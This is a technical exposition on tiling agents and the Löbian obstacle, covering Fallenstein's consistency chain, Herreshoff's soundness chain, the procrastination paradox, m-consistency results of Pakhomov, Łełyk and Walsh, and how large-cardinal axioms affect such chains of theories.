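3. ZFC proves that every Pₖ is consistent. The natural numbers form a set in which PA's axioms hold, so PA is consistent and Con(PA) is true. Then all the axioms of P₁ hold in that set too, so P₁ is consistent, and by induction the same is true of Pₖ for every k. In particular, Pₙ is consistent, and so is T₀.
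4. ZFC has now proved "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". Turned round, this is "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
5. The second theorem again completes the argument outside ZFC. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would prove Con(ZFC) by step 4, so ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is consistent.
6. Suppose finally that some later theory Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Tₙ can verify the contradiction, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), so Tₙ is inconsistent too. Working back one theory at a time, we find that T₀ is inconsistent, which step 5 has excluded.

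In step 3, ZFC has to prove a single statement about all k. If ZFC is consistent, no ordinary number codes a contradiction in it, so the n of step 1 exists only in nonstandard models. Separate proofs for P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on would not cover Pₙ for such an n.

### What the reference theory has to prove

ZFC is far stronger than this proof requires. Step 3 uses it to show that every Pₖ is consistent, and step 5 applies the second theorem to it. Any consistent theory would do if it contains PA, proves that every Pₖ is consistent, and has axioms that an algorithm can list. When Łełyk and Walsh build chains for stronger kinds of consistency, they use a weaker reference theory, which consists of a fragment of PA plus the axiom that all the finite iterations of the relevant consistency statement hold.

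PA itself is too weak to be the reference theory. If ψ(n) were "n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in PA", every Tₙ would still prove Con(Tₙ₊₁), and therefore Con(PA), since Tₙ₊₁ contains PA. But Con(PA) would be the statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, which the theories must not be able to prove. The collapse lemma would then apply with PA + Con(PA) as the base theory, because PA + Con(PA) proves that every theory in the chain contains it and that each proves the next one consistent. All the theories would therefore be inconsistent.

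### Why consistency makes these theories sound

The consistency of the whole chain implies that each Tₙ is sound. The only axiom of Tₙ that does not come from PA is ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁), which is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA's axioms are also true, so every theorem of Tₙ is true.

The same step fails for Herreshoff's chain because his axioms state that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, which the consistency of Tₙ₊₁ does not guarantee. The derivation of his false theorem F, "for some n, ψ(n) is false", does not carry over to the consistency chain because it requires inferring F from "Tₙ₊₁ proves F". Con(Tₙ₊₁) does not justify that inference, since F is a Σ1 sentence.

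If ZFC is consistent, T₀ proves neither F nor Con(ZFC), the negation of F. An agent that uses T₀ therefore draws no conclusion about whether its successors will ever reach a number at which the condition fails. An agent that uses Herreshoff's T₀ wrongly concludes that they will.

The chain needs ZFC to be consistent in order to continue forever, but the agents would prove only truths even if ZFC were inconsistent. In that case, infinitely many numbers would code contradictions, because one can pad a proof of a contradiction with superfluous lines. Starting from any Tₙ, there would be a next number m at which the condition fails, and Tₙ would have the same theorems as Pₖ, where k is the distance from n to m. Every Pₖ is sound, since it adds only true consistency statements to PA, so every agent in the chain would still prove only truths. But the agent that uses Tₘ would have only the theorems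 of PA and could not prove its successor's theory consistent.

### Which goals the chain serves

Con(Tₙ₊₁) is enough for the Π1 goals discussed earlier, such as never destroying the world, meeting a fixed deadline or doing at least as well as the fallback in discounted utility. For any such goal, a parent that uses Tₙ can check that n does not code a contradiction in ZFC, derive Con(Tₙ₊₁) and complete its argument for building a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor, with n + 1 in place of n.

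Each theory also proves the consistency of theories further down the chain. T₀ proves Con(T₁), and it also proves that T₁ proves Con(T₂). Since Con(T₂) is a Π1 theorem of a theory that T₀ has proved consistent, T₀ proves Con(T₂) as well. Repeating this argument gives Con(T₃), Con(T₄) and so on, each with its own proof.

Con(Tₙ₊₁) is not enough for the goal that a button eventually gets pressed. The parent cannot prove that its successor's conclusions about the button are true, so it will not rely on them to justify building the successor, even though they are true. A comment on the post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes this restriction and relates it to the procrastination paradox. The consistency chain rejects some successors that would have done well, but it never approves one because of a false theorem. In Herreshoff's chain, by contrast, a parent approves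 a successor that may act on the false theorem F.

### How strong the later theories remain

Each theory in the chain contains the next. The axiom that Tₙ₊₁ adds to PA is a Π1 sentence, because its condition is a finite check and its conclusion is a consistency statement. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves this axiom and that all Π1 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, so Tₙ proves the axiom too. As in Herreshoff's chain, Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove Con(Tₙ₊₁), although Tₙ can, and one might worry that after enough generations the successors would prove very little.

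Fallenstein answers this worry with proof-theoretic ordinals. On the definition that Pakhomov and Walsh use, a theory's *proof-theoretic ordinal* is the least upper bound of the lengths of the mechanically described orderings that the theory can prove to have no infinite descending sequence. PA's is ε₀. On any sensible definition, including this one, a theory that contains another has an ordinal at least as large, so the ordinals of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on never increase. They also cannot decrease infinitely often, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, the same fact that ended every line of agents using T+1, T+2 and the rest. The ordinals must therefore all be equal from some T_N on, and an agent that starts with T_N can have an endless line of successors with the same proof-theoretic ordinal as its own.

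The note only conjectures that every theory in the chain has the ordinal ε₀. Under the definition above, this follows from the standard proof-theoretic result that adding a true arithmetic sentence to PA does not raise its ordinal. For the definition to apply, PA's language first needs a variable for sets, so that it can express the absence of infinite descending sequences.

But this also shows that the ordinal is a coarse measure, because it gives PA and T₀ the same value even though T₀ proves Con(PA). And since every Tₙ contains PA by definition, it is unsurprising that its ordinal doesn't fall below ε₀.

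The argument that showed what Herreshoff's successors keep also shows that every Tₙ contains every Pₖ. Every Tₙ proves the consistency of a theory that contains PA, so every Tₙ contains P₁, then by the same reasoning P₂, and so on. Every successor therefore still proves Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)), and all later statements in this sequence.

None of the theories in the consistency chain proves Goodstein's theorem, although all of Herreshoff's theories do. Suppose that Tₙ proved that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The axiom that Tₙ adds to PA states that every number passes some mechanical check. PA alone would then prove that for every starting number m there is a number s such that either the sequence from m is at 0 after s steps or s fails the check. So PA would prove that a search for such an s always ends. Since the axiom is true, no number fails the check, and the search would therefore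 find the length of the Goodstein sequence from m. But those lengths grow faster than the output of any program that PA can prove halts on every input. An agent in the consistency chain would therefore not approve the Goodstein machine that every agent in Herreshoff's chain accepts.

### A condition that stays false once it fails

A version of the condition in Visser's chain also works for the consistency chain. With ZFC as the reference theory, the new condition is "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". If ZFC is consistent, PA proves every instance of it, as it does of the original. The only difference is that if a number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the new condition also fails at every later number.

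This difference matters in *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post about a related construction. The post describes an endless chain of truth predicates Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂, …, in which each predicate applies to formulas that contain only predicates with higher numbers. To prove that the axioms for these predicates are consistent, one supposes in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent and then decides which formulas each predicate applies to, starting from the highest number because each predicate depends on the later ones. The original condition leaves no highest number to start from, since some axioms remain in force beyond every contradiction. A reply to the post therefore proposes the new condition. Under it, if n is the first number that codes a contradiction, Trₙ and all later predicates can apply to nothing, and one can then settle Trₙ₋₁, Trₙ₋₂ and so on back to Tr₀.

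The consistency proof for the consistency chain does not need the new condition, but with it T₀ can prove in a single theorem that *all* the later theories are consistent. We argue in T₀, which proves Con(T₁). Suppose that some later theory is inconsistent, and let Tₖ be the first such theory, so that Tₖ₋₁ is consistent. There are two cases.

- No number up to k − 1 codes a contradiction in ZFC. Then Tₖ₋₁ proves Con(Tₖ). But it can also verify the contradiction in Tₖ, so Tₖ₋₁ is inconsistent after all.
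- Some number up to k − 1 does code a contradiction in ZFC. Then the condition fails at k as well, so Tₖ has the same theorems as PA. Since Tₖ is inconsistent, so is PA, and so is T₁, which contains PA.

Both cases are impossible. The argument against the second case would fail under the original condition, because ψ(k) may hold even if ψ(k − 1) fails. So for a Π1 goal, the first agent can rely on the conclusions of all its descendants at once. It still can't prove that each descendant will be able to certify the next, because that would again require Con(ZFC).

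### A condition about the chain itself

Fallenstein's note ends with a version that needs no set theory. Here ψ(n) means "n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in T₀". So T₀ has the axiom "if 0 is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in T₀, then T₁ is consistent". The diagonal lemma allows the axiom's condition to refer to T₀ itself. PA can still check the condition, because deciding whether a number codes a proof in T₀ only requires recognising PA's axioms and this one extra axiom.

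The consistency proof becomes shorter. Suppose that T₀ is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. As before, PA refutes ψ(n), so Tₙ has the same theorems as PA, Tₙ₋₁ has the same theorems as P₁, and T₀ has the same theorems as Pₙ. But T₀ is inconsistent, so Pₙ is too. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that if every Pₖ is consistent, then T₀ is too. The later theories are then consistent for the same reason as before. This proof doesn't use Gödel's second theorem, because a contradiction in T₀ now cuts the chain short directly, without going through ZFC.

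This version assumes that every Pₖ is consistent, which is a weaker assumption than the consistency of ZFC. ZFC proves it, as step 3 of the earlier proof showed, and it is a Π1 statement, so it is true if ZFC is consistent. It also follows from the Σ1-soundness of PA, which means that PA stays consistent when one adds true Π1 sentences to it. PA itself is then consistent, and if P₀, …, Pₖ are all consistent, so is Pₖ₊₁, because it adds only true Π1 sentences to PA. Anyone who accepts that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers is therefore committed to this assumption, whatever they think of infinite sets.

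The collapse lemma does not apply to this version either. The statement "for every n, ψ(n)" is now Con(T₀). If T₀ is consistent, it cannot prove Con(T₀), and neither can PA, which T₀ contains.

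## How much trust an endless chain can carry

In Herreshoff's chain, every agent fully trusts its successor, but every theory proves a false sentence. The consistency chain's theories prove only truths, but an agent that uses one can rely on its successor only for Π1 goals. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no condition substituted for ψ(n) gives both full trust and only true theorems. Yudkowsky wrote up their theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced that report together with Fallenstein's note on the consistency chain.

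### The procrastination theorem

Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be an endless sequence of theories that contain PA, and suppose each Tₙ proves the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. By the theorem, these theories have only nonstandard models, so each proves at least one false statement. The proof below assumes that a single algorithm, given n, lists the axioms of Tₙ.

Imagine an endless line of agents in which agent n uses the theory Tₙ. Their only task is that one of them, no matter which, must press a button. Each agent follows the rule that it presses the button unless its theory proves that a later agent will. Let P(n) mean "agent n presses the button", and let Later(n) mean "for some k > n, P(k)". The rule is then

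P(n) ↔ Tₙ does not prove Later(n).

P appears on both sides of this equivalence because Later(n) is about what the other agents do. The diagonal lemma still gives a formula P for which PA proves the equivalence for all n.

1. Reason in Tₙ about agent n+1. If it presses the button, then Later(n) is true.
2. If it does not press the button, then by the rule Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1). Tₙ has the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so Later(n+1) is true. An agent that comes after n+1 also comes after n, so Later(n) is true in this case too.
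3. So Tₙ proves Later(n). This holds for every n.
4. By the rule, no agent presses the button. Every sentence Later(n) is therefore false, although Tₙ proves it.

The argument does not depend on how the theories come to prove each other sound, so it applies to Herreshoff's chain and to any variant with a different condition.

### Leaving the button to a successor

Fallenstein and Soares describe a single agent that can either press a button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next time step. The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is fine. Since every later step is the same, it waits forever. They compare it to a person who is always about to start some piece of work.

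In their formal version, pressing the button is the fallback action and has utility 1, and waiting has whatever utility the same policy obtains at the next step. An agent whose theory contained its own soundness schema could prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove this, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC, and they warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They report that a system by Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of proofs to get around the obstacle, has the paradox in almost the same form.

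Leaving the button to a successor does no harm if the line of agents is finite. Suppose four agents use PA+3, PA+2, PA+1 and PA, in that order, and follow the same rule. The last agent has no successor, and PA, being consistent, does not prove that a later agent will press the button, so the last agent presses it. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it proves that the last agent will press, and the agent that uses PA+1 leaves the button alone. The two agents before it do the same, because each can prove that its successor will either press the button or be right to leave it. All three are correct, because the last agent does press the button. An endless line has no last agent whose press would make such conclusions true.

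Discounting also removes the paradox. If pressing the button at step t is worth 1/2ᵗ, pressing it at once is worth 1 and leaving it to a later step is worth at most 1/2, so the agent presses it at once. In a LessWrong discussion, jessicata suggests that one can probably prove optimality for any continuous utility function, such as a discounted one. Continuity means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The original button goal is not continuous. A history in which an agent presses the button after a billion steps agrees for a billion steps with one in which nobody ever presses it, but only the first achieves the goal. A drawback of continuity, which jessicata raises as a question in the same comment, is that for some t, a wonderful civilization that lasts t steps and then dies out is almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

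### Degrees of trust between consistency and soundness

The procrastination proof uses only the soundness schema's instance for Later(n+1), and the logical form of that sentence shows how strong the instance is. "Agent k presses the button" means that no number codes a proof of Later(k) in Tₖ, which is a Π1 sentence. Later(n) puts "for some k" in front of it, which makes it a *Σ2 sentence*, one of the form "for some k, every number passes this check". The goal that from some time on, a server never fails again has the same form.

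This leaves room for chains with more trust than Con(Tₙ₊₁) but less than the full schema. Logicians measure these intermediate levels of trust by *m-consistency*, which different authors define and number differently. Łełyk and Walsh call a theory m-consistent if adding all true Πm sentences as axioms produces no contradiction. Over a weak base theory, this is equivalent to the truth of all the theory's Σm theorems and to the truth of all its Π(m+1) theorems. In this numbering, 0-consistency is ordinary consistency and 1-consistency is Σ1-soundness.

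The last column of the table shows, for each level, whether an algorithm can list an endless chain of theories that all have the property and each prove that the next one has it.

| Property | Theorems that must be true | Example of a goal | Endless chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | The world is never destroyed | yes |
| 1-consistency | Σ1 and Π2 | Someone eventually presses the button | yes |
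| 2-consistency | Σ2 and Π3 | From some time on, the server never fails again | no |
| Soundness | all | Any goal that arithmetic can express | no |

For consistency, the answer comes from the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay. Łełyk and Walsh state it as a positive result, that a computable chain of sound theories exists, and a negative result, the collapse lemma.

For 2-consistency, Łełyk and Walsh start from Pakhomov and Walsh's earlier theorem that no algorithm can list a sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. This holds even if the theories contain only BΣ1, a weak fragment of PA. The button argument also proves this for theories that contain PA. If each Tₙ proves that all Σ2 theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, then each Tₙ proves the false Σ2 sentence Later(n), so none of them is 2-consistent.

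Unlike the collapse lemma, the theorem on 2-consistency does not require any theory to prove that the whole chain works. The statement "for every n, some number codes a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is 2-consistent" is a Π2 sentence. If it is true and T₀ is 2-consistent, then by the definition of m-consistency, adding it to T₀ causes no contradiction, whether or not anyone can prove it. The argument Pakhomov and Walsh used for the collapse lemma, which removes the first theory from the sequence, then works with the added sentence in place of a proved one. This argument fails for 1-consistency because a theory that is only 1-consistent may contradict a true Π2 sentence.

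### A sound chain for the button goal

Pakhomov and Walsh showed that an endless chain does exist at this lower level. In such a chain, a parent can prove that its successor is right whenever the successor concludes that someone will eventually press a button, which a parent in the consistency chain could not prove.

The consistency chain fails if its axioms are strengthened to the form "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound". The sentence F, "for some n, ψ(n) is false", is Σ1, so a theory that trusts its successor's Σ1 theorems can infer F from "Tₙ₊₁ proves F". The same step made every theory in Herreshoff's chain prove F. The chain needs a condition whose failure is too complicated for the theories to infer in this way.

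Łełyk and Walsh use such a condition in their general construction. With PA as the base theory and ZFC as the reference theory, it leads to theories Tₙ that consist of PA and the axiom

if every Σ1 sentence that ZFC proves by a proof with a number up to n is true, then Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound.

Suppose ZFC is Σ1-sound, which is a stronger assumption than its consistency. Then the condition is true for each n. Each instance concerns only finitely many Σ1 sentences, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves each instance and Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound. The statement that the condition fails for some n is now a Σ2 sentence, and the Σ1-soundness of Tₙ₊₁ does not let Tₙ infer that sentence from its provability in Tₙ₊₁.

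The proof that these theories are sound is close to the one for the consistency chain.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC proves a false Σ1 sentence. Take the smallest n for which the condition fails. The axiom of Tₙ is then true because its condition is false, so Tₙ is sound. This makes the axiom of Tₙ₋₁ true, and so on back to T₀. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is not Σ1-sound, then T₀ is.
2. Now step outside ZFC, and suppose that T₀ proves a Σ1 sentence σ that is false. ZFC + ¬σ can verify this, so by step 1 it proves that ZFC is Σ1-sound.
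3. A Σ1-sound theory is consistent with every true Π1 sentence, and ¬σ is a Π1 sentence. So ZFC + ¬σ proves that ZFC + ¬σ is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
4. ZFC therefore proves σ, which contradicts the assumption that ZFC is Σ1-sound. So T₀ is Σ1-sound.
5. T₀ proves that T₁ is Σ1-sound, which is a Π2 sentence. All Π2 theorems of a Σ1-sound theory are true, so T₁ is Σ1-sound, and so are all later theories. Every axiom in the chain is therefore true.

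The drawback of this chain is the time an agent needs to check the new condition. Checking ψ(n) only requires decoding n, but for the new condition the agent has to find, for each of the Σ1 sentences concerned, a number that passes the check, and the sentence sets no limit on its size.

The button story shows that this drawback is unavoidable. Suppose agent n presses the button if it has not found a proof of Later(n) within f(n) steps, where f is a computable function. A finite computation now settles whether an agent presses the button, so Later(n) is a Σ1 sentence. Step 2 now requires only Σ1-soundness, so each Tₙ proves Later(n) by the same argument as before. If every agent found its proof in time, nobody would press the button, and these sound theories would have false theorems. So at least one agent runs out of time and presses it. It follows that for every computable f, some agent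 needs more than f(n) steps to prove that its successor is Σ1-sound, since otherwise a slightly larger computable function would give every agent time to prove Later(n). An endless line of agents can therefore justifiably trust each other's Σ1 conclusions only if no computable function bounds the time they spend certifying their successors.

### Chains that no algorithm can list

The theorem on 2-consistency covers only sequences that an algorithm can list. Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a more complicated sequence could succeed, for instance one that a computer could produce if it had a subroutine that correctly decides whether any program halts. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how one describes the sequence.

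One way to define the sequence of theories is with a formula that means "a is an axiom of theory n", called the slice encoding. Another is with a formula that means "k is the number of a program that lists the axioms of theory n", called the index encoding. For computable sequences the choice makes no difference, because each theory can prove which theory comes next. For more complicated sequences, a theory may be unable to prove this, and it then matters whether Tₙ proves the 2-consistency of "whatever theory the formula assigns to n+1" (the uniform version) or of one particular program's theory, perhaps without being able to prove that this theory is the next one (the non-uniform version).

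Here are their results for 2-consistency.

| Description of the sequence | A chain exists with a formula of the form | No chain exists with a formula of the form |
|---|---|---|
| Slices | Π1 | Σ1 |
| Indices, uniform | Π2 | Σ2 |
| Indices, non-uniform | not settled by their results | Σ2, if each theory proves that there is a next one |

The chains in the table exist over PA and over any other sound theory that contains a certain fragment of it. The same pattern holds for 3-consistency and higher levels, with correspondingly larger numbers. The computer with the halting subroutine can decide any Π1 formula, so it could decide which axioms belong to which theory in a suitable chain. But any sequence of programs it computes has a Σ2 description, so under the uniform version it could not produce the chain as a sequence of programs.

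The simple formula in the first row comes from Craig's trick. The condition on an axiom of Tₙ begins with "there is a number s such that", which would make the formula too complicated. Łełyk and Walsh therefore replace the axiom with a conjunction that repeats it enough times for the conjunction's Gödel number to exceed a suitable s. This bounds the search for s, so the extra unbounded quantifier is no longer needed.

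The index encoding is the natural one for agents that build their successors, since a parent has to write down a particular program. If the parent is a deterministic program in a computable world, one can compute each successor's program from its parent's. The whole sequence is then computable, and the original theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh rules out a computable sequence of 2-consistent theories that each prove the 2-consistency of the next.

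### Trust in statements about all sets of numbers

At a still higher level of trust, no endless chain exists, however complicated its description. Walsh (2020) considers theories that can also speak about sets of natural numbers in *Reflection Principles and Ordinal Analysis*. The base theory is ACA₀, which proves the same sentences about numbers alone as PA. A *Π¹₁ sentence* has the form "for every set X of natural numbers, …", where the rest mentions no other sets and quantifies only over numbers. Since a set can code an endless sequence of inputs, "whatever inputs the user gives over time, the machine eventually switches off" can be written in this form. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true.

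By Walsh's theorem, there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories containing ACA₀ in which each proves the Π¹₁-soundness of the next. This can be proved using proof-theoretic ordinals. Suppose one such theory, U, proves that another, V, is Π¹₁-sound. Placing all the mechanically described orderings that V proves to have no infinite descending sequence end to end gives one long ordering. "This ordering has no infinite descending sequence" is a Π¹₁ sentence, so U can prove that every piece has this property, and therefore that the long ordering does too. U can also prove this after one more element is added at the end. Since the long ordering is at least as long as V's proof-theoretic ordinal, U's ordinal is strictly larger. An endless chain would therefore produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

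We can therefore assign each Π¹₁-sound theory an ordinal rank that measures how long such a chain starting from it can be. Walsh proves that for theories containing a somewhat stronger base, ACA₀⁺, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal. Agents that require this much trust thus cannot avoid the limit that ended every line of agents using T+1, T+2 and so on.

### Why the consistency chain is possible

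None of these theorems applies to the consistency chain, because its theories prove too little about each other. Each Tₙ in the chain is PA plus one true Π1 sentence. Łełyk and Walsh use a strengthened form of Gödel's second theorem, which implies that adding true Π1 sentences to PA never yields a proof that PA is 1-consistent. Since Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, Tₙ cannot prove that Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent, so the hypotheses of the procrastination theorem and the theorem on 2-consistency both fail. The collapse lemma does not apply either, because, as Fallenstein notes, PA cannot prove that the whole chain works.

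The theories in the consistency chain are sound and therefore 2-consistent, but no parent can prove this about its successor. Agents that use these theories do not procrastinate forever. If agent 0 does not press the button, T₀ has proved that a later agent will, and since T₀ is sound, one will.

Walsh's theorem applies to theories that can express statements about sets. One can build the consistency chain on such a theory, ACA₀, instead of PA. Every theory in the chain then has the same proof-theoretic ordinal, ε₀. If each theory also proved the next one's Π¹₁-soundness, the ordinal would have to fall at each step.

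## What large-cardinal axioms do to the chains

Most of the chains so far build on PA, and their condition ψ(n) is about contradictions in a reference theory, either ZF or ZFC. An agent that also has to reason about sets would need a stronger base theory, such as ZFC or ZFC with a large-cardinal axiom. A condition about ZF then fails to protect the chain, because it works only as long as the theories in the chain cannot prove that ZF is consistent.

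### Inaccessible cardinals

Set theory builds sets in stages numbered by ordinals. Each stage adds every set whose elements all appeared at earlier stages. Let V_α be the collection of sets that appear before stage α. V_ω, for example, contains the finite sets whose elements, elements of elements, and so on are also finite.

A cardinal κ is *inaccessible* if it has three properties:

- κ is uncountable, that is, larger than the set of natural numbers.
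- If a set has fewer than κ elements, it also has fewer than κ subsets.
- Any collection of fewer than κ stages before κ has an upper bound before κ.

The size of the set of natural numbers has the second and third properties, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and finitely many finite numbers have a finite bound. An inaccessible cardinal is out of reach of smaller sets just as infinity is out of reach of finite ones. *Very large cardinals* (Lücke, 2025) traces the idea to Felix Hausdorff's work on the arithmetic of infinite sizes. Hausdorff's version, now called weakly inaccessible, replaces the second property with the weaker requirement that κ is not the next cardinal after a smaller one.

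If κ is inaccessible, V_κ is a model of ZFC. Most of the axioms are easy to check. The set of natural numbers appears soon after stage ω, and this is before stage κ because κ is uncountable. Pairs, unions and power sets appear at most a few stages after the sets they come from, so they also appear before κ, since there is no last stage before it. Choice holds because every element of the set it requires has already appeared.

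Replacement, which is harder to verify, states that if a rule assigns a set to each element of some set x, the assigned sets form a set. It fails in V_(ω+ω) because the rule that assigns the ordinal ω+n to each number n has values at stages with no bound before ω+ω. It holds in V_κ because the second and third properties imply that every set there has fewer than κ elements, so the sets assigned to the elements of x appear at fewer than κ stages. By the third property, those stages have a bound before κ, so the set of all the assigned sets also appears before κ.

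ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists proves that ZFC has a model, and hence Con(ZFC). So by Gödel's second theorem, ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent.

The new axiom proves much more than Con(ZFC). V_κ has the same natural numbers as the whole universe of sets, so every true sentence of arithmetic holds in it, including Con(ZFC). V_κ is therefore a model of ZFC + Con(ZFC), so that theory is consistent too. The same argument works for each further consistency statement.

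### The ladder of consistency strength

Set theorists compare such theories by *consistency strength*. Hamkins (2025), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, defines a theory S as at most as strong as a theory T if a fixed background theory, such as PA, proves Con(T) → Con(S). S is strictly weaker if the background theory does not also prove Con(S) → Con(T).

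If a consistent theory T contains PA and proves Con(S), then S has strictly lower consistency strength than T. If S were inconsistent, T could verify the contradiction and, since it also proves Con(S), would be inconsistent too. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves Con(T) → Con(S). If PA also proved Con(S) → Con(T), T would prove its own consistency, contradicting the second incompleteness theorem.

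Let Zₖ be ZFC plus the axiom "there are at least k inaccessible cardinals", so that Z₀ is ZFC. Each theory after Z₀ proves the consistency of the one before it. In Zₖ₊₁, let κ be the inaccessible cardinal with exactly k inaccessible cardinals below it. These k cardinals are still inaccessible in V_κ, so V_κ is a model of Zₖ.

The ladder continues far beyond these theories. If κ is a *Mahlo cardinal*, a larger kind, V_κ is a model of ZFC with arbitrarily large inaccessible cardinals. *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* (Meadows 2025) describes three ways in which set theorists usually find that one large-cardinal axiom is at least as strong as another. The stronger cardinal may have the weaker one's defining property, as every measurable cardinal is inaccessible. Or there may be examples of the weaker kind below the stronger cardinal, as there are many measurable cardinals below each Woodin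 cardinal. If neither holds, the sets below the stronger cardinal may form a model of the weaker axiom.

### When the agents know too much

Fallenstein's note on the consistency chain takes PA as its base theory. The derivations from here to the end of the part on adopting new axioms apply the note's proof and Gödel's theorem to stronger theories. Except where a source is named, they were worked out for this report.

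Suppose the base theory B proves Con(ZF), as ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal does. Then B proves "for every n, ψ(n)" as a single statement, and therefore proves that the whole chain works. By the collapse lemma, every theory in the chain is then inconsistent. This holds for both Herreshoff's chain and the consistency chain, since the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ includes Con(Tₙ₊₁).

The problem already arises with B = ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZF). But each Tₙ would prove Con(ZFC), and hence Con(ZF), because it would prove the consistency of Tₙ₊₁, which contains ZFC. The collapse lemma then applies with ZFC + Con(ZFC) as the base theory, just as it did when the base and reference theories were both PA. An agent that reasons in ZFC therefore cannot use a condition about ZF.

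No contradiction in ZF is involved in any of this. The inconsistency arises because the agents can prove that the chain continues forever.

### An extra axiom for the first agent

Suppose that the base theory stays PA and only the first agent receives the additional axiom Con(ZF). The two kinds of chain react differently.

In Herreshoff's soundness chain, T₀ proves the false sentence F, "for some n, ψ(n) is false". F is equivalent to the negation of Con(ZF), so adding Con(ZF) makes T₀ inconsistent. An agent built on this chain therefore cannot accept Con(ZF), which is true and which most set theorists accept.

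In the consistency chain, T₀ is sound if ZFC is consistent, and adding a true axiom to a sound theory leaves it sound. PA proves that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is, so a first agent that uses PA + Con(ZFC) can prove that every theory in the chain is consistent and that each one proves the consistency of the next. An agent that uses T₀ alone cannot prove that its line of successors will continue.

But the first agent cannot pass this knowledge on. T₁ does not prove Con(ZFC). If the successor's theory were PA + Con(ZFC), the first agent would have to prove that theory consistent. It could do so with a further axiom, Con(PA + Con(ZFC)), but a third generation would require yet another. Keeping Con(ZFC) for a fixed number of generations brings back the finite descent through T+2, T+1 and T.

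### Moving the reference theory up

If all the agents are to use a strong base theory, the reference theory R has to be stronger still. Take B = Zₖ, ZFC with k inaccessible cardinals, and R = Zₖ₊₁. Let Tₙ consist of Zₖ and the axiom

if n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in Zₖ₊₁, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

As before, if Zₖ₊₁ is consistent, Tₙ can prove Con(Tₙ₊₁) by checking the number n. To prove that the theories are consistent, let P₀ now be Zₖ, and let Pₘ₊₁ be Pₘ + Con(Pₘ).

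1. Reason in Zₖ₊₁, and let κ be the inaccessible cardinal with k others below it. V_κ is a model of Zₖ, so P₀ is consistent.
2. Con(P₀) is then a true sentence of arithmetic, and V_κ has the ordinary natural numbers, so Con(P₀) holds in V_κ. V_κ is therefore a model of P₁ too. By induction, it is a model of every Pₘ, and every Pₘ is consistent.
3. The rest of the argument is Fallenstein's, with Zₖ in place of PA and Zₖ₊₁ in place of ZFC. So if Zₖ₊₁ is consistent, every theory in the chain is consistent too.

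The proof requires R to show that *every* Pₘ is consistent, and proving Con(B) alone would not be enough. Suppose R were only B + Con(B). Each theory in the chain contains B and proves the consistency of the next, which also contains B, so each proves Con(B) and therefore contains R. By the same reasoning, each would also prove Con(R), and the chain would collapse. The same happens if R is P₂, P₃ or any other Pₘ.

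An additional inaccessible cardinal is more than R needs. PA with the single axiom "every Pₘ is consistent" is enough, and this theory is consistent if the axiom is true. The large cardinal is useful because it gives a reason to believe the axiom.

The chain's designer has to trust a theory that none of the agents can prove consistent. If the agents' base theory is Zₖ, the designer assumes the consistency of Zₖ₊₁. For the agents to use Zₖ₊₁ themselves, the designer has to rebuild the chain with a reference theory above Zₖ₊₁.

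Ensuring that all the agents' theorems are true requires a further assumption. With PA as the base theory, it was enough that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers. With Zₖ, one must also assume that the theorems about numbers that Zₖ proves by reasoning about infinite sets are true. They are true if k + 1 inaccessible cardinals exist, because V_κ is then a model of Zₖ with the ordinary natural numbers. The consistency of Zₖ₊₁ alone does not guarantee that they are true, although consistency is still enough for Π1 goals.

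The same change of reference theory repairs Herreshoff's chain, but the chain's false theorem is then about a stronger theory. Every theory in the new chain proves that Zₖ₊₁ is inconsistent. Since the existence of k + 2 inaccessible cardinals would imply that Zₖ₊₁ is consistent, every agent could prove that there are at most k + 1 of them. This bound would not be evidence about sets, because it comes entirely from the designer's choice of condition.

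### A condition that needs no higher rung

A designer can avoid looking for a stronger R by using the self-referring condition "n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in T₀". Fallenstein states this version for PA. The same proof works when P₀ is any base theory B that contains PA.

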